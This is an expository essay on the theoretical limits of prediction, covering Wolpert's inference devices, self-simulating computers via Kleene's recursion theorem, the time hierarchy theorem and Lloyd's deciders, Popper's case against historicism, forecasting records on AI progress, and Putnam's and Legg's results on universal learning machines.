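Wolpert calls a device *universal* if it strongly infers every other device in its universe and weakly infers every function under consideration. A universe can contain at most one universal device, because two would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible. Wolpert's statement that no universe can hold more than one strong inference device refers to universal devices in this sense. Devices that are not universal may still strongly infer less powerful ones, and the theorem does not guarantee that a universal device exists.

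A universal device could also be universal only for a moment, because Wolpert counts the same machine at a later time as a second device, a copy of the first. It would need infinitely many possible setups. Wolpert calls these results, "somewhat tongue in cheek", a monotheism theorem and an intelligent design theorem.

### Questions that a device cannot ask

Wolpert's third kind of limit concerns which questions a device can consider. He calls a device *self-aware* if it records both an answer and the question that answer is meant to address, and if any of its questions can occur with either answer.

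Suppose Device 1 can consider 10 yes-or-no questions. It has 20 possible combinations of question and answer, so Device 2 needs at least 20 questions to ask about each of them. Device 2 therefore has at least 40 combinations, and Device 1 would need at least 40 questions to ask about those. No finite numbers satisfy both requirements, so at least one device cannot ask everything about the other. For the same reason, a self-aware device with finitely many questions cannot ask everything about itself.

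A deadline can decide the outcome of Lewis and Richardson's race between a predictor and its subject, but it doesn't affect Wolpert's result, because his inference devices run out of questions no matter how much time they have.

### Devices that are usually right

The theorems so far concern inference that is guaranteed to be correct, but a forecaster may only need to be right most of the time. Wolpert also assigns probabilities to histories and measures how accurately one device infers another. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The *accuracy* is the expected score with the best setup for each question, averaged over the questions. It is 1 for a device that is always right and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

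With this measure, the second theorem becomes, in Wolpert's words, "barely true". Two distinguishable devices can infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1 if the conflicting setups seldom occur together. In one version of Wolpert's example, both devices are in their first setup 94 per cent of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 2 per cent of the time. Both accuracies are then about 0.98.

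A stricter limit returns if the setups are statistically independent. Suppose that each device has two setups, +1 and −1, that Device 1 is in setup −1 with probability α, and that Device 2 is in setup −1 with probability β. If Device 1 infers Device 2 with accuracy ε₁, and Device 2 infers Device 1 with accuracy ε₂, then Wolpert's bound is

ε₁ε₂ ≤ max |αβk² + αkm + βkn + mn|,

where k = z₁ + z₄ − z₂ − z₃, m = z₂ − z₄ and n = z₃ − z₄. The maximum is over the sixteen ways of setting each of z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ to 0 or 1. Trying all sixteen shows that the right-hand side is simply the probability of Device 1's more common setup multiplied by the probability of Device 2's.

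If both devices use their two setups equally often, α = β = ½ and the bound is

ε₁ε₂ ≤ ¼.

Two devices can reach this limit with accuracies of ½ each. Each then answers one question about the other device perfectly and guesses at the second, so it is right 75 per cent of the time on average. If each device is instead in one of its setups 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 0.81 and restricts them much less.

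The proposition bounds the product of the two devices' accuracies, although Wolpert's 2017 introduction describes it as a result about the product of their error probabilities. The difference matters because the product of the error probabilities can be zero, when one device infers the other perfectly. Wolpert's comparison of the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is loose, because that principle sets a minimum for the product of two uncertainties, while the proposition sets a maximum for the product of two accuracies.

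The formulas in Wolpert's proof also give a more informative limit when α = β = ½. Let z₁ to z₄ now be the probabilities that the devices give the same answer in each of the four combinations of setups, and let a = z₁ − z₄ and b = z₂ − z₃. The accuracies are ε₁ = |a + b|/2 and ε₂ = |a − b|/2. Their sum is the larger of |a| and |b|, which is at most 1. So if one device is perfect, the other can't do better than guessing.

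### How much the theorems rule out

Scott Aaronson complained in Scientific American that the conclusion had always seemed obvious, and he doubted that Laplace would have disagreed with it. His complaint about obviousness applies best to the first theorem.

The failure that the first theorem guarantees may also be unimportant, because it may concern only a single contrived question about the device's own answer, which anyone else can settle by looking at that answer. Wolpert grants that the limitation is often irrelevant, because people usually want to predict particular things. In a universe with at least three possible histories, any one function can be inferred by some device. This result offers limited reassurance, since the device in Wolpert's proof infers the function by having a suitable "no" answer available for every question. But the first theorem gives no reason to think that a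 given forecaster can't predict tomorrow's weather or an election.

The second theorem applies more broadly, because the function that a device fails to infer can be another ordinary forecaster's conclusion. Even so, the number of guaranteed failures is small. Wolpert shows that Device 1 fails to infer at least three different yes-or-no functions if Device 2 infers Device 1, the two are distinguishable, and their conclusions are neither always the same nor always opposite. A universe with only ten possible histories already has 511 such functions, counting a function and its negation as one. The proof also relies on particular pairs of questions, so two weather forecasters who each want to know what the other will announce are not necessarily in Alice and Bob's position.

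Wolpert's theorems give no reason to stop looking for a theory of everything, by which physicists mean a set of fundamental laws. In his framework, the laws determine which histories belong to U, and nothing in the proofs prevents a device's designer from knowing them all. A physicist who knew every law would still give the wrong answer to "Is your answer no?", but the error wouldn't mean that a law was missing. Some readers drew much larger conclusions from the theorems. The physicist Philippe Binder suggested that physicists looking for unified laws could hope at best for a "theory of almost everything", and Live Science's *Why There Can't Be a Theory of Everything* advised giving up the search.

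Wolpert's theorems hold under any physical laws, so they can't show how much more a particular set of laws rules out. *The View from Within* (2026) fixes one simple physical theory and works out what an observer inside it can learn about the future or the past, given different amounts of initial information.

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, design an optical experiment that runs a given predictor on the experiment's own description and then steers a photon to the detector that was not predicted. The design works only if the prediction can reach the controls during the same run. Wani and colleagues stress that the experiment is a worst case, so the predictor can still be accurate on almost every ordinary experiment.

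## Simulating a world that contains the simulator

The experiment of Wani and colleagues requires a computer to use a description of a system that includes the computer itself. One might doubt that this is possible, because a complete model stored in the computer would have to contain the stored model, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Running the model looks even harder, because the simulated computer would also be simulating a computer.

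A program can obtain its own complete text, and a computer can calculate the complete future state of a world that includes it, so this intuition is wrong as stated. The limits are timing and storage.

### How a program obtains its own text

Consider this instruction:

Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. The instruction contains only a copy of its first half, which the reader uses twice.

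The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that the same trick works for any task a computer can perform. He stated and proved the result in two lines of a short paper, according to Moschovakis's *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states that for any program A that takes the text of a program and a further input w, there is a program R that, given only w, does what A would do if given R's own text and w.

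To prove this, let F be a program that reads the text of any program M and writes a new program:

*On input w, run M on M's own text and call the result r. Then run A on r and w.*

F only writes this program and doesn't run it, so F always stops. Now give F its own text. It writes the program R:

*On input w, run F on F's own text and call the result r. Then run A on r and w.*

When R runs F on F's own text, the result r is the text of R. R then runs A on that text. If A prints the text it receives, R is a program that prints its own text. Programmers have written such a program in C that is 80 characters long.

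Fenner points out that R constructs its own text during the first part of its run rather than starting with it. Having the text is not enough to find out what the program will do. For example, a program whose only instruction is to run its own text on the same input starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and none of them ever stops.

### The self-simulation lemma

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2025) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that entire universe. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on someone's computer.

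Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which is everything else. Let w₀ be the state of the environment at the start and n₀ the contents of the computer's memory, including its program. Time passes in steps, and after h steps the laws of the universe produce the state

g(h, w₀, n₀) = (wₕ, nₕ).

The proof assumes that the function g is computable, meaning that some program can calculate it for any starting state and any h. It also assumes that the universe contains a computer that can run any program, read its data from the environment, and add memory whenever it needs more.

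Now choose h and consider the following task. Given a program n and an environment w, calculate g(h, w, n), the state of the universe h steps after the computer starts running n. Some program can perform this task, because g is computable. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program n* that performs it on its own text. Given w₀, this program outputs

g(h, w₀, n*),

which is the state that the universe reaches if the computer starts with n*. If we load n* into the computer, it therefore calculates the future of the universe it is in, including the contents of its own memory. This is the self-simulation lemma. The same n* works for every initial environment, but a different h generally needs a different program.

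The regress is not a problem, because the simulated computer does not have to finish its own simulation. Suppose a computer needs 50 steps to simulate one step of its universe. It then needs 50,000 steps to compute the state of the universe at step 1,000. In that state, the simulated computer has simulated only 20 steps, and the computer inside its simulation has not finished simulating its first. The output only has to include these partial simulations.

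Wolpert gives the example of a laptop with expandable memory. You load the program and give it the current state of everything outside the laptop, including you. You then isolate the laptop and let it run until it outputs the joint state of the laptop and its surroundings at a chosen time. You could not tell whether you were the original or the simulated copy, so Wolpert concludes that we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

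The lemma is not evidence that we are simulated. Wolpert does not assume that our universe satisfies the two conditions, and notes that cosmology might rule out a computer whose memory can grow without limit. The lemma can also apply to an isolated part of a larger universe, described coarsely, as long as the coarse description evolves deterministically. Even then, the laptop needs a memory with at least as many possible states as its surroundings, because it has to store w₀.

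### Why the answer comes too late

Wolpert's companion lemma is that a self-simulating computer always finishes after the moment it describes. The proof compares the lengths of two strings of digits. Suppose that the computer finished at or before step h. Wolpert's definition of simulation requires it to stop at that point, with nothing in its memory but the answer. At step h its memory would therefore contain a description of the environment and of that same memory:

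nₕ = ⟨wₕ, nₕ⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is a string that encodes the pair a and b. If nₕ is 1,000 digits long, the string on the right must encode those 1,000 digits and the state of the environment as well. It is therefore longer than 1,000 digits, so the two sides cannot be equal.

The proof assumes that the code for a pair is always longer than the second item in the pair. Wolpert states a weaker assumption, that adding an item never makes a code shorter, which is not quite enough. Suppose a blank memory is the agreed code for "the room is dark and the memory is blank". If a computer with a blank memory is in a dark room, its memory already holds a correct description of the whole situation. A code that always uses at least one extra digit for the environment rules this out.

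The lemma also depends on the requirement that the answer stay in memory. A computer in a sealed, dark room could display at eleven o'clock the forecast "At noon the room will be dark and my memory will be blank", and then erase its memory. The forecast would be complete and correct, and it would come an hour early. It would not contradict the lemma, because nothing in the room would still hold the forecast at noon. If the computer printed the forecast, a complete description of the room at noon would have to include the printout, and the problem of length would return.

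A complete answer that stays in memory thus arrives too late to be a forecast. The lemma doesn't show how late, and Wolpert leaves open how the shortest possible delay depends on the laws of the universe and the size of the environment. Computing a later step need not take longer. For example, a program for step 101 may finish before a program for step 100, as long as each finishes after the step it describes.

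### Simulations that cheat

Wolpert's definition also includes some computers that hardly simulate anything. One such computer stays blank until step h, when someone copies the state of the environment into its memory. Its output then correctly describes the universe at step h, but the computer has only observed the environment.

Wolpert excludes such cases with a *shielding* condition. After some early step, nothing in the environment may affect the computer, so the computer has to calculate the environment's later states from the data it already has.

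A shielded computer can still make its own part of the problem trivial, which Wolpert calls a milder kind of cheating. It stores w₀ and then only counts until step h. Its memory at step h is easy to describe because it contains w₀ and a counter that reads h. After step h, the computer calculates the environment's state at step h and adds this to the description of its own memory.

Another version calculates continuously. Suppose it finishes reading in its data at step 10. It then calculates the state of the universe at step 10 and finishes at step 40. Next it calculates the state at step 40 and finishes at step 90. It can continue like this forever, and each description of its universe will be correct but one calculation out of date when it is finished.

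### A program that consults its own predictor

The delay lemma concerns complete descriptions, but a predictor may only need to answer one yes-or-no question about a program. A result now called the time hierarchy theorem limits how quickly it can do so. Hartmanis and Stearns proved the theorem in *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (1965).

Suppose that every program has 1,000,000 steps in which to answer yes or no, and that failing to answer counts as no. A predictor P reads the text of any program and predicts its answer. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program D that obtains its own text, runs P on it and gives the opposite answer. Suppose D uses 1,000 steps for everything except running P.

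| Steps P takes on D | P's forecast | What D does | P is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | yes | answers no at step 901,000 | wrong |
| 900,000 | no | answers yes at step 901,000 | wrong |
| 1,200,000 | no | runs out of time, which counts as no | right |

If P takes 999,000 steps or fewer, D has time to do the opposite of what P predicts. P can be right about D only if P is so slow that D runs out of time before getting the forecast. A reliable predictor exists, because P can run any program for 1,000,000 steps and report what happened. Such a predictor takes longer than the program itself, because it also has to count the steps. In the halting problem, by contrast, there is no deadline and therefore no reliable predictor.

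In this example, a predictor that took between 999,000 and 1,000,000 steps might escape the argument. But the theorem is about budgets that grow with the length of the input, and Hartmanis and Stearns showed that multiplying such a budget by a constant doesn't change what programs can compute within it, so the few extra steps needed to reverse the forecast don't matter. A predictor that is right about every program with a given budget must sometimes exceed that budget itself.

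Like Scriven's silent subject, D works out the forecast for itself, and the step counts settle the race that Lewis and Richardson described.

### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the time hierarchy theorem to people, animals and machines that make decisions. Lloyd calls them "deciders" and assumes that a computer could in principle simulate them. One example is a dog that must fight if it has not chosen to flee by a certain time. The theorem implies that any general method of finding out what deciders will choose must sometimes take longer than the deciders take to choose.

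The same applies to deciders who try to predict their own choices. In Lloyd's words, it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". Lloyd thinks people feel free, even if the laws of physics fix their choices, because they cannot in general know a decision before working through it.

This explanation goes further than the proof, which, like other diagonal arguments, shows only that some cases must be hard to predict. Lloyd gives the counterexample of a restaurant in Santa Fe where Lloyd always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Lloyd's wife always knew the order in advance, even though Lloyd studied the menu at length and felt free to choose anything until the last moment.

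Lloyd also proposes a four-question test for deciders to give themselves. Do I make decisions? Do I make them by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I model my own behaviour, at least partly? Can I predict my decisions beforehand? According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. But most people can predict some of their decisions, such as whether they will go to work tomorrow. The theorem contradicts only those who claim to have a general method of predicting their decisions that is always quicker than making them.

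Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, objects that Lloyd's argument does little to rule out prediction by other people. To predict Bob, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than he has, and she must keep her predictions from him. Aaronson adds that Bob's freedom seems more threatened if Alice can predict him than if he can predict himself.

### Measuring a system from inside

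The self-simulating laptop starts with exact data about its surroundings, but Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can use measurements to distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system is deterministic.

Suppose a computer's memory has eight possible states and the rest of the room has two. If every combination is possible, the whole room has sixteen states, but the memory can hold only eight different records, so some states of the room must share a record. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) restates the general principle that an observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if the observer's own state is the same in both. This principle does not depend on counting states.

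An observer may still be right about the actual state. The blank computer in the dark room is right under the code described above, but if its memory would also be blank with the light on, its memory does not distinguish the two situations. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) derives severe restrictions on self-observation and self-control from a similarly general model of physical interaction.

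Breuer's theorem is compatible with the self-simulation lemma because Wolpert's program never measures the computer's memory. The program constructs its own text by Kleene's method and must be given data only about the environment.

### The shortcuts that remain

An embedded predictor can finish a forecast before the event and keep it in memory if the forecast is coarse. A laptop can correctly forecast at eleven that at noon it will be switched on, at 40 degrees and with its disk half full. This forecast takes far fewer digits than the laptop's memory can hold, so the string-length proof does not apply. Lloyd's wife also needed only a coarse description, because she predicted his order without simulating the thoughts that led to it. Wolpert suggests studying approximate simulation but has no results yet on how much time it would save.

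Another shortcut is to predict only part of the world. If the output leaves out the computer's own memory, the equation nₕ = ⟨wₕ, nₕ⟩ never arises. The computer can then finish early if the rest of the world is simple enough to calculate faster than it happens. Some decision-makers are simple too, such as Lloyd's thermostat, which has two internal states, "too cold" and "OK". Any more capable machine can predict it completely. Unlike D, it is too simple to run a predictor and do the opposite.

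A predictor can also be faster than its subject, and by the time hierarchy theorem it needs to be only slightly faster. Aaronson gives the example of a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million digits, that is about 0.14 per cent more steps, ignoring constant factors, which can be large in practice. The predictor must be a separate machine from its subject, because a computer cannot run faster than itself.

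## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

A scientific community that tries to forecast its own discoveries is in much the same position as a computer that simulates itself, because the forecasters belong to the community and a good forecast adds to what the community knows. Karl Popper concluded that no science can predict the course of history. He was arguing against historicism, by which he meant the view that scientific laws make such predictions possible, and Marxism was his main example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper was briefly a Marxist in Vienna in 1919, but was later appalled that Austrian Marxists in effect welcomed fascism as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism.

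The preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that corresponds to theoretical physics.
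5. Historicism aims at such a science, so it fails.

According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935. He thought they showed that historicism was a fruitless method, but not that it was false, and he intended the five steps to refute it. The steps still allow some social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. Popper ruled out forecasts of history only so far as new knowledge affects it.

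Most of the dispute concerns step 2, for which Popper had a short argument and a long one. The short argument is that nobody can know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Popper found this convincing but did not consider it a proof. He referred readers to his work on predicting machines for the proof.

### The short argument

*Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* (Baczyński, 1999) is a Polish study of Popper's case against determinism. It gives the short argument that if we could find out now what science will have achieved in a thousand years, we would already have those achievements, and they would no longer lie in the future.

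This argument proves less than it seems to. If a physicist in 1895 had worked out the special theory of relativity and had good grounds for believing it, there would have been no contradiction, and relativity would have been discovered in 1895 instead of 1905.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a similar objection with the example of a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers on a multiple-choice exam, because it is impossible to know an answer one doesn't know. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any question whose answer the students don't know.

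In symbols, let K₀ be the set of theories that scientists accept today and K₁ the set they will accept in 2100. New knowledge is the set of theories in K₁ but not in K₀. Scientists accept none of these theories today, but that follows from the definition and would be true even if the set were empty.

Popper can reply that the set is not empty, because knowledge does grow. Mises Wire accepts this as a reasonable bet about the future but denies that logic alone establishes it. With this extra premise, the short argument shows that forecasters have not yet stated and justified everything that science will find. It does not show how much they have missed or whether the missing part will matter to historians.

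The short argument has another gap when a theory already exists but scientists do not yet accept it. Baczyński notes that Popper counts the later acceptance of such a theory as growth of knowledge. But we can predict that other people will accept a theory without accepting it ourselves. For example, a sociologist might predict that a discipline will adopt a mistaken theory because most of its younger members have built their careers on it. The short argument covers this case only if scientists accept theories for good reasons, so that evidence of a theory's future acceptance is also evidence for the theory.

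### What a forecaster can know about a discovery

A forecaster can know a lot about a discovery without knowing its content. According to Mises Wire, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set. Astronomers who planned to photograph the solar eclipse of 1919 could predict that they would soon have evidence on whether the sun bends starlight as Einstein's theory implied, without knowing what that evidence would show.

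Forecasts of this kind can be enough for a historian. Someone who expected television could also have expected politicians to use it, without knowing how the circuits would work. So step 3 does not follow if step 2 concerns only the content of discoveries. Popper could answer that the details often decide the consequences. A forecast that someone will find a cheap source of energy leaves out whether a single country can control it, which might matter more than the price.

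Mises Wire also argues that Popper could be right about future knowledge in general while Marxists were right that capitalism is doomed, because people can know some things about the future without knowing everything. A follower of Popper might respond that an unforeseen discovery could rescue capitalism, so a Marxist would have to know that none will. This demand is fair, but it can sometimes be met. For example, people can be confident that no one will build a perpetual-motion machine even if they can't foresee the next century of physics. A Marxist would need comparably strong grounds for thinking that no invention could save capitalism.

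The short argument also does not prevent one person from predicting what another will learn. A teacher can predict that a class will be able to prove Pythagoras's theorem by June, and can write out the proof in advance. A laboratory that keeps a result secret can predict what its rivals are about to find. Popper replies in the 1957 preface that his proof also applies to whole societies of interacting predictors. If we treat all the world's scientists as one predictor, no colleague remains outside who might already know the answer. Wolpert did the same when he counted an overseer and its demons as a single machine. This answers the objection, but it limits step 2 to discoveries that nobody in the society has made, so a government with a secret weapon could still predict part of its neighbours' history.

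### The three arguments of 1950

Popper's longer argument begins with his paper *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). Laplace's intelligence needs a possibly infinite amount of perfectly precise information, so no experiment could test whether such an intelligence is possible. Popper replaced it with a "predictor", a machine that is part of the physical world and obeys its laws. As Baczyński explains, this machine measures a limited region with limited precision, and its task is to forecast events in a system sufficiently isolated from outside influences. Determinism then becomes the claim that, for every such task, a machine can be built to perform it. Popper gave three arguments that this claim is false even in classical physics, and Rummens and Cuypers reply to each of them.

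The first is that a machine cannot describe its own act of describing. Popper later illustrated this with a man drawing a map of the room he is in. However long he works, the map never shows the stroke he is currently making. Rummens and Cuypers class this as a limit on how much the predictor can know, and they have already assumed that their predictor has unlimited knowledge and memory.

Unlimited memory removes the difficulty. A memory with infinitely many numbered places can use the even places to describe the room and the odd places to hold a copy of its own entire contents, because there are as many odd numbers as whole numbers. No real machine has such a memory, so this does not help an actual forecaster. But even a finite machine can do more than Popper's mapmaker, since a program can construct its own text and calculate the complete state of its world if it is allowed to finish late.

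Popper's second argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent set of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list it. Popper imagines someone later asking the machine whether the information it then holds is consistent. He argues that the machine cannot predict today whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a better predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message. The message is a physical event, which the machine can predict.

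This reply needs qualifying, because a question about a physical object can contain a mathematical one. Suppose a computer works through every possible deduction from the predictor's information and stops if it finds a contradiction. Whether it will ever stop is a question about a physical object, but the answer would also settle whether the information is consistent. A predictor that refused all mathematical questions would therefore have to refuse this one too. The example adds little to Popper's argument, though, because a forecast usually has a date, and anyone with a faster copy of the computer can run it to find out whether the original will have stopped by noon tomorrow.

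The third argument is that a machine cannot hold enough information about its own state to predict itself accurately. Rummens and Cuypers dismiss it for the same reason they dismiss the first. But more memory does not solve the whole problem, because a machine changes its state when it takes in information about that state.

Takács defends Popper on this point and objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case where the predictor is its own subject. Takács adapts MacKay's argument about the clockwork brain to a man who reads a computer's forecast of his next decision. Following Popper, Takács adds that a predictor that affects its subject forms a single system with it, so predicting the subject becomes a kind of self-prediction.

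This version has the same gap as MacKay's, because the man may still do what he reads. Takács in effect allows for this by writing only that the prediction "can" become obsolete once the man knows it. The prediction is guaranteed to fail only if the man is a contrarian subject. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers that case obvious and of no consequence for determinism, since nobody can predict an action while acting so as to disprove the prediction.

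Popper had doubts as well. Rummens and Cuypers read a remark near the end of his 1950 paper as an apparent admission that his arguments are not fully convincing. In his 1957 preface, he called his proof complicated and wrote that simpler proofs might well exist.

### The Open Universe

Popper developed the argument further in his book *The Open Universe*, which he wrote mostly in the 1950s and published in 1982. There he defines "scientific" determinism as the claim that a predictor inside any closed physical system can forecast the system's state at any future time, as precisely as anyone wants. Popper argues first that no predictor can forecast all its own future states. It therefore cannot forecast everything it will do to its surroundings, and so cannot forecast the surroundings with unlimited precision.

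A predictor can still be as precise as its disturbance of its surroundings allows, which for an astronomer is very precise. To do better, it would need what Popper called a "one-way membrane", through which it could receive information about a system without affecting it. Rummens and Cuypers agree that no such membrane can physically exist.

Popper's definition also requires a forecaster to be able to calculate in advance how accurate the initial measurements must be. He used a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to argue that this is sometimes impossible, because tiny initial differences can grow without limit. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, noted that people would now call this chaos. This second argument does not depend on the predictor being embedded, since an outside observer with imperfect instruments would have the same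 trouble. Maynard Smith accepted both arguments. He had already rejected Laplace's picture because nothing smaller than the universe could store the necessary information.

Other readers doubted that Popper had refuted determinism. Baczyński reports W. B. Gallie's objection that earlier conditions may determine an event even if nobody can finish the calculation beforehand. Once the event has happened, we can see that a full enough description of those conditions implied it. Popper conceded that he had not refuted this kind of determinism, which he thought no argument or experiment could refute. He wanted to refute the belief that science can improve its forecasts as much as we like.

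Anthony O'Hear objected that the argument covers only knowledge about one's own knowledge. A determinist can give up forecasts about their own knowledge and keep all the others. Baczyński thinks objections like this expose weaknesses in the argument, and warns that Popper's defenders can escape any criticism by saying he meant a different kind of determinism.

O'Hear's objection is persuasive as a defence of determinism in physics. It is less helpful to a historicist, because step 2 concerns a society's knowledge of its own future knowledge. Popper's proof is nevertheless too weak to establish step 2, because a society that cannot predict all of its future results might still predict most of them, including those that change history.

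### How well people forecast discoveries

Whether people can predict discoveries in practice is a separate, empirical question. Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970) recounts a lecture from about 1920 in which the mathematician David Hilbert said he hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He thought that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental about ten years later, but the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Hilbert died in 1943. Hilbert, who understood both problems as well as anyone, had misjudged which was closer to a solution.

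The Forecasting Research Institute has scored a larger set of forecasts, from a tournament it held in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the institute's 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the standard in July 2025.

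The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. On this question, the superforecasters' figure scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI systems, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation than it would be for a single surprise. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. These errors probably have a common cause, since language models improved faster than most people expected, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated errors would be. However, the forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

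Forecasters could have answered the olympiad question well without knowing how to build such a system or how to solve any olympiad problem. Their errors therefore do not support Popper's short argument, and accurate forecasts would not have refuted it. The accuracy of the forecasts also has no bearing on the arguments about predicting machines, which concern what a predictor can never do, however skilled it is. The record is relevant to step 3 when that step is read as a practical claim about historical forecasts that depend on when a discovery arrives. The median expert in the tournament expected an olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, so a historian who relied on either forecast in 2022 would have placed the event five or ten years too late.

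## Why no learning rule predicts every sequence, and what randomness buys

Forecasters who misjudge the date of a discovery can learn from the mistake. But in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can learn to predict everything that follows a pattern, however much data it is given.

Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. He argued that if such a definition existed, a machine that followed it would be a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reduces the argument to two conditions that no machine can meet together. The machine must eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every sequence that some program can generate, and it must itself be computable.

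One simple rule for predicting binary digits is to predict whichever digit has appeared more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie. We can build a sequence that this rule gets wrong at every step by running the rule and writing down the opposite of each prediction.

| Step | Digits so far | Rule predicts | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
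| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is wrong at every step, even though the sequence follows a simple pattern. A different rule, "predict the opposite of the last digit, starting with 0", gets this sequence right from the second digit onwards. But reversing each of that rule's predictions produces the sequence 111111…, which the first rule gets right from the second digit onwards. For every computable rule, a program can generate a sequence that the rule always gets wrong by running the rule and reversing each prediction. Someone with a copy of the rule could write out this sequence in advance, without waiting to hear the predictions.

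A learning rule that gives probabilities instead of definite predictions still fails on some sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) constructs such a sequence by choosing at each step a digit to which the rule gives a probability of at most one half, so the probability the rule gives to the correct next digit never approaches one.

Carnap replied that some computable patterns do not matter. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence that has a special colour at the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it. A program can learn all the deterministic laws of this kind, so the proof does not apply to them, but such a program misses patterns that people can recognise.

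Putnam thought that scientists avoid this limit in another way. On his account, they accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far, and settle on the true one if anybody ever proposes it. But if a program generates the proposals, there will be some pattern that it never proposes, and Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's method is no better off than Carnap's.

### A universal predictor that nobody can run

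In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that detects every computable pattern. In its simplest version, it takes a weighted average of the forecasts of all computable predictors, and after each digit it shifts weight towards those that gave that digit a high probability. Suppose each forecast receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the digit that occurred. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the average's total penalty will never exceed that predictor's by more than 10 points, on any sequence of any length.

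The average is not computable, because no program can list all the computable predictors without also listing programs that sometimes never answer. A refined version, by Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, is limit-computable, which means a program can approximate its forecasts ever more closely but cannot determine how close they are. Using the approximation requires stopping it at some point, and if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. Allowing limit-computable predictors does not avoid the problem, because Sterkenburg shows that for any such predictor, the diagonal argument produces a limit-computable sequence that defeats it.

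### How complex a good predictor must be

Putnam's argument leaves open whether a short program could predict every sequence of moderate complexity. Legg proved that none can in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program for it, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

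The proof measures the length of the program in Putnam's construction. If a predictor is 500 binary digits long and the instruction "run this predictor and reverse its answer" takes another 50, together they generate a sequence that has a complexity of at most 550 and that the predictor fails to predict. The predictor therefore cannot master every sequence up to that complexity. In general, a predictor that masters every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant.

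Legg describes a predictor only slightly longer than n that masters every sequence generated by a program of length up to n. It stores the number of these programs that produce digits forever. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then follows one that agrees with the data. But no program can find this number for every n. Legg also shows that beyond some n, which he puts at around 1,000, mathematicians working from a fixed set of axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor masters all the sequences.

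The theorem concerns predictors that master *every* sequence up to a given complexity. Even a trivial predictor can master some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 eventually succeeds on a million random digits followed only by zeros.

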